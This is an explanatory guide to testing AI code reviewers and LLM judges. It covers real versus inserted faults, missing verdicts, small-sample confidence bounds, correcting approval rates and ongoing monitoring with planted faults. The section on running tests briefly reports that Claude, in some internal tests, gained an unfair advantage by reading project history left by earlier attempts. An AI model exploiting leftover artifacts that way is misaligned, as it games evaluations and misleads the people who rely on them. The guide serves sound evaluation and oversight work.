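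A team can build a test set from past bugs by tracing each one to the pull request that introduced it, as *CR-Bench* does. *CR-Bench* excludes bugs whose faulty lines came from several pull requests, because no single review could have caught them. It also labels each bug's severity. Every reviewer it tested caught high-severity bugs more often than less severe ones, so an overall catch rate depends partly on the mix of severities in the test set.

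The most useful faults for testing a reviewer are those made by the author whose work it will review. Han (2026) argues in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* that a reviewer can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss the ones a particular author tends to make.

A team can insert faults where it has too few real ones, such as critical bugs, but inserted faults are often easier to catch. Mahmud tested 12 models on real and inserted bugs in the same 42 circuit designs. The models missed the real bug in 28 of 504 cases and the inserted bug in only 9 of 504. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, the reviewers' F1 score fell by 92% when only real samples counted. A team should therefore report results for real and inserted faults separately.

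A team can also discard inserted bugs that are unrealistic. *BuggyMLE* (2026) rates the realism of bugs inserted into machine-learning code from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means open sabotage with an invented comment to justify it, while a 4 or 5 means the bug resembles an honest mistake.

The sound items need checking too. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) assumed that its source code had no vulnerabilities before the researchers inserted some, so if a reviewer found an older one, it was counted as a false alarm. Whenever a reviewer rejects a supposedly sound item, a person should check whether the reviewer is right. The test set should also include sound work on difficult problems. *Checking the Checkers* describes a reviewer that rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter.

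People should label the items before reading any reviews, because they may defer to a review, as some annotators working with Rosset and colleagues may have done. A second person can settle disagreements between the labels and the reviews, but the team should keep the original labels.

### Running the test and counting the results

Each run should start from a clean copy of the environment. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the project history left by earlier attempts. If the test uses a past bug, the project history may also contain the fix, so the history in the reviewer's copy should stop at the change under review.

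Repeated runs show how consistent the verdicts are, and whether requiring several approvals would help. If a is the share of faulty items that the reviewer approves in a single run and b the share it approves in both of two runs, the correlation between the runs is

ρ = (b − a²) / [a·(1 − a)].

Suppose a is 30% and b is 15.3%, so ρ is 0.3. Han considers a pipeline that requires five approvals, where half of all outputs are faulty and the reviewer never rejects sound work. If the reviews were independent, 0.24% of accepted outputs would be faulty. With this correlation, 4.7% would be, about 20 times as many.

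The results of one run might look like this invented example:

| Items | Number | Rejected | Approved | No usable verdict | Rejected, of usable verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-severity faults | 20 | 16 | 2 | 2 | 89% |
| Medium-severity faults | 20 | 12 | 6 | 2 | 67% |
| Low-severity faults | 20 | 6 | 13 | 1 | 32% |
| Sound work | 60 | 5 | 52 | 3 | 9% |

The first three percentages are catch rates, and the last is the false-rejection rate. Missing verdicts need their own column. If the team counted the two missing high-severity verdicts as approvals, the catch rate would fall to 80%, and the team couldn't tell a lenient reviewer from a broken connection. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counts each unreadable verdict as half an approval and half a rejection, which would give 85% here. Leaving missing verdicts out is also risky if the reviewer tends to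 return none on the hardest items. The safest approach is to report how many are missing and the possible range of the catch rate, which is 80% to 90% for these 20 faults.

To measure precision, someone has to judge the findings that match no known fault, since some will be real faults. Half the items in this set are faulty, so the team should then recalculate precision for the share of faulty work it expects in use.

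### How much a small test can show

Suppose a reviewer catches all 20 of 20 planted faults. If its true miss rate is m, and the faults are independent, it has a (1 − m)²⁰ chance of doing so. The largest miss rate that still gives at least a 5% chance is

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9%.

The perfect score is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a reviewer that misses about one fault in seven. The same calculation for other perfect scores gives:

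| Faults caught | Miss rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 45% |
| 10 of 10 | 26% |
| 20 of 20 | 14% |
| 59 of 59 | 5% |
| 299 of 299 | 1% |

If only five of the 20 faults are critical, the table's first row applies to those five. Running the reviewer five times on the same 20 faults doesn't count as testing it on 100, because it may miss the same kinds of fault each time. The table also applies to false alarms. A reviewer that rejects none of 20 sound items could still have a false-rejection rate of 14%.

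A set of 20 to 50 items is enough to expose a reviewer that approves nearly everything, or to show a large improvement after a prompt change. A set that small can't show that a reviewer is safe to use as the only check on a payment system.

### Correcting the approval rate

Once the team knows a reviewer's error rates, it can estimate how much of an author's work is really sound. Let s be the share of sound work, A the approval rate, c the catch rate and r the false-rejection rate. The approved outputs are the sound ones that the reviewer accepts plus the faulty ones it misses:

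A = s·(1 − r) + (1 − s)·(1 − c).

Jain and colleagues base their correction on this equation. Subtracting 1 − c from both sides leaves s·(c − r) on the right, so

s = [A − (1 − c)] / (c − r).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends correcting the raw approval rate with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests. Suppose a reviewer approves 91.8% of outputs, catches 25% of faults and falsely rejects 4% of sound work. It therefore approves 75% of faulty outputs and 96% of sound ones, so the share of sound outputs is (0.918 − 0.75) / (0.96 − 0.75) = 80%. This means 20% of the work is faulty, compared with the roughly 8% suggested by the raw approval rate.

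For a reviewer that always approves, A is 1 and both c and r are 0, so the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. This happens because the reviewer would approve everything whether the author's work was all sound or all faulty.

A reviewer that almost always approves isn't much better. If the catch rate in the example were really 20%, the answer would be 74%, and if it were 30%, the answer would be 84%. The approximate standard error is

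√[A(1 − A)/n + (1 − s)²·c(1 − c)/m₁ + s²·r(1 − r)/m₂] / (c − r),

where n is the number of outputs reviewed in use, and m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of faulty and sound test items. With 1,000 outputs and 100 test items of each kind, the 95% margin for the lenient reviewer is about 19 percentage points either way. For one that catches 85% and falsely rejects 5%, it is about 6 points.

The correction also assumes that the error rates from the test still apply to the author's current work. Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. They found that stronger models make fewer surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, and more mistakes that fit into a coherent argument. If a reviewer caught 17% of an author's faulty work and wrongly rejected 5% of the sound work, a team using the 68%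 figure would estimate that 96% of the work was sound when only 80% was.

If a judge is less accurate on one model's answers than on another's, it can reverse a comparison between them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened the gap to 33 points, because the judge was much worse at evaluating Gemma's answers. Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval for the difference of −64 to +53 points, which is too wide to be useful.

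A method called PPI++ starts from human labels for a sample of each model's answers and gives the judge's verdicts less weight when the judge is poor. It correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at about 15 points. Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's error rates for each model, with confidence intervals, alongside any corrected score.

### The regression across several judges

Jain and colleagues applied the approval equation to 14 models at once. Each model wrote feedback and judged the feedback from all 14, which gave 196 approval rates. They used these rates to estimate 42 unknowns, three for each model: the share of its feedback that was valid and its two error rates as a judge. They chose the values that best reproduced the approval rates while staying close to the known values for models whose feedback people had labelled.

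Without any labelled authors, the largest error in an author's estimated share of valid feedback was 15.8 percentage points. One labelled author was enough to match the best voting rule. With five of the six labelled authors used for calibration, the error averaged 1.2 points across six tests. Each test covered only the one remaining author, so the largest error for a single author may have been higher.

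The team also estimates that labelling the output of five models took 200 hours, and five authors supplied roughly 5,000 feedback items. Four of the six authors had nearly the same share of valid feedback, between 92.8% and 93.5%. Predicting each author's share from the average of the other five would give a mean error of about 2.3 points, so the regression's advantage is smaller than it first appears.

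The method assumes that each judge's error rates are stable across authors, which Jain and colleagues call a strong assumption. Six similar authors are too few and too alike to test the assumption well, and the drop from 68% to 17% shows how badly it can fail. A team that switches to a much stronger author should label some of the new author's work before using the regression.

### Checks while the reviewer is in use

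Anthropic recommends monitoring agents in use, but notes that live data comes without correct answers. A team can create cases with known answers by planting faults. It copies a real change, inserts a fault and sends the copy through the normal review, while separate software prevents the copy from being merged whatever the reviewer decides. If the team planted five faults a week for twelve weeks and the reviewer caught all 60, that would be enough to put its miss rate for faults of that kind below 5%.

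People should also audit a random sample of approvals, because planted faults cover only the problems somebody thought of. Suppose the reviewer approves 1,000 outputs and rejects 100, of which people confirm 70 as faulty. An audit of 60 approvals finds three faulty outputs, or 5%, which suggests that about 50 of the 1,000 approvals are faulty. The reviewer's estimated catch rate is then 70 / (70 + 50), or 58%. But with a sample this small, the true share of faulty approvals could plausibly be between 1% and 14%, which puts the catch rate between 33% and 88%. The team can narrow the range by combining several months of audits, as long as the models stay the same.

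An alert on the approval rate takes less work than an audit. If a reviewer checks 200 outputs a week and normally approves 79% of them, chance alone will rarely take the weekly rate below 70% or above 88%. A rate outside that range should prompt an audit. The author may have improved, the reviewer may have become more lenient, or the software may be counting empty reviews as approvals.

A reviewer's approval rate can stay steady while it approves more faulty work. Suppose 80% of an author's work is sound, and the reviewer catches 85% of faults and wrongly rejects 5% of sound work. It then approves 79% of all work. If the share of sound work falls to 70% and the catch rate falls to 58%, the reviewer still approves 79%, but the share of approved work that is faulty rises from about 4% to 16%. A team could detect the lower catch rate by planting faults and counting how many the reviewer catches.

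A team should repeat the full test when it changes the author or reviewer model, or makes a major change to the reviewer's prompt or tools. Part of the test set should stay fixed so that the team can compare versions, and part should come from the new author's mistakes. Rosset and colleagues used a helpful rule when they let an AI agent improve their reviewer's prompts. Software reversed any change that made the reviewer accept more failed runs, even if overall agreement with people had improved. A second agent checked that the first wasn't copying test examples into the prompts. A team that tunes its own prompts should also keep some items hidden until the final test.

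### Why a code change doesn't prove a finding right

Once a reviewer is in use, the easiest statistic to collect is how often the author changes the code after a finding. Cursor, which sells a code reviewer called Bugbot, uses a model to check at merge time whether the author resolved each reported bug. In *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, Zhao reports that authors resolved 52% of Bugbot's findings when it left beta in July 2025, and infers that "the rest were false positives". The rate later rose to 78%.

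Cursor asked the authors about individual cases and found that the model had classified nearly all of them correctly. That supports the count of resolved findings, but it doesn't show that the resolved findings were right or the unresolved ones wrong. OpenAI's figures on its own reviewer have the same limit. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) points out that developers sometimes change a flagged line for unrelated reasons. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) treats applying an edit, closing a discussion and fixing the fault as separate events.

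In an invented example, a reviewer reports 100 findings, of which 60 are real. The author changes the code for 45 of the real findings and 15 of the false ones. Uptake and precision are both 60%, but a team that used code changes to decide which findings were real would misjudge 30 of them, the 15 false ones that led to changes and the 15 real ones that didn't.

*Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) applies a more careful method to over 22,000 review comments. A model first classifies whether each comment asks for something the developer could act on and, if so, whether the developer addressed it. This excludes praise and vague remarks, but it still measures whether developers address comments rather than whether the comments are correct.

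To measure how often the reviewer's findings are correct, the team can have someone judge a random sample of them without seeing how the author responded. If a finding includes a test that reproduces the problem, software can run that test on the code before and after the revision. If a valid test fails before the revision and passes after it, that is good evidence that the fault was real and the author fixed it.
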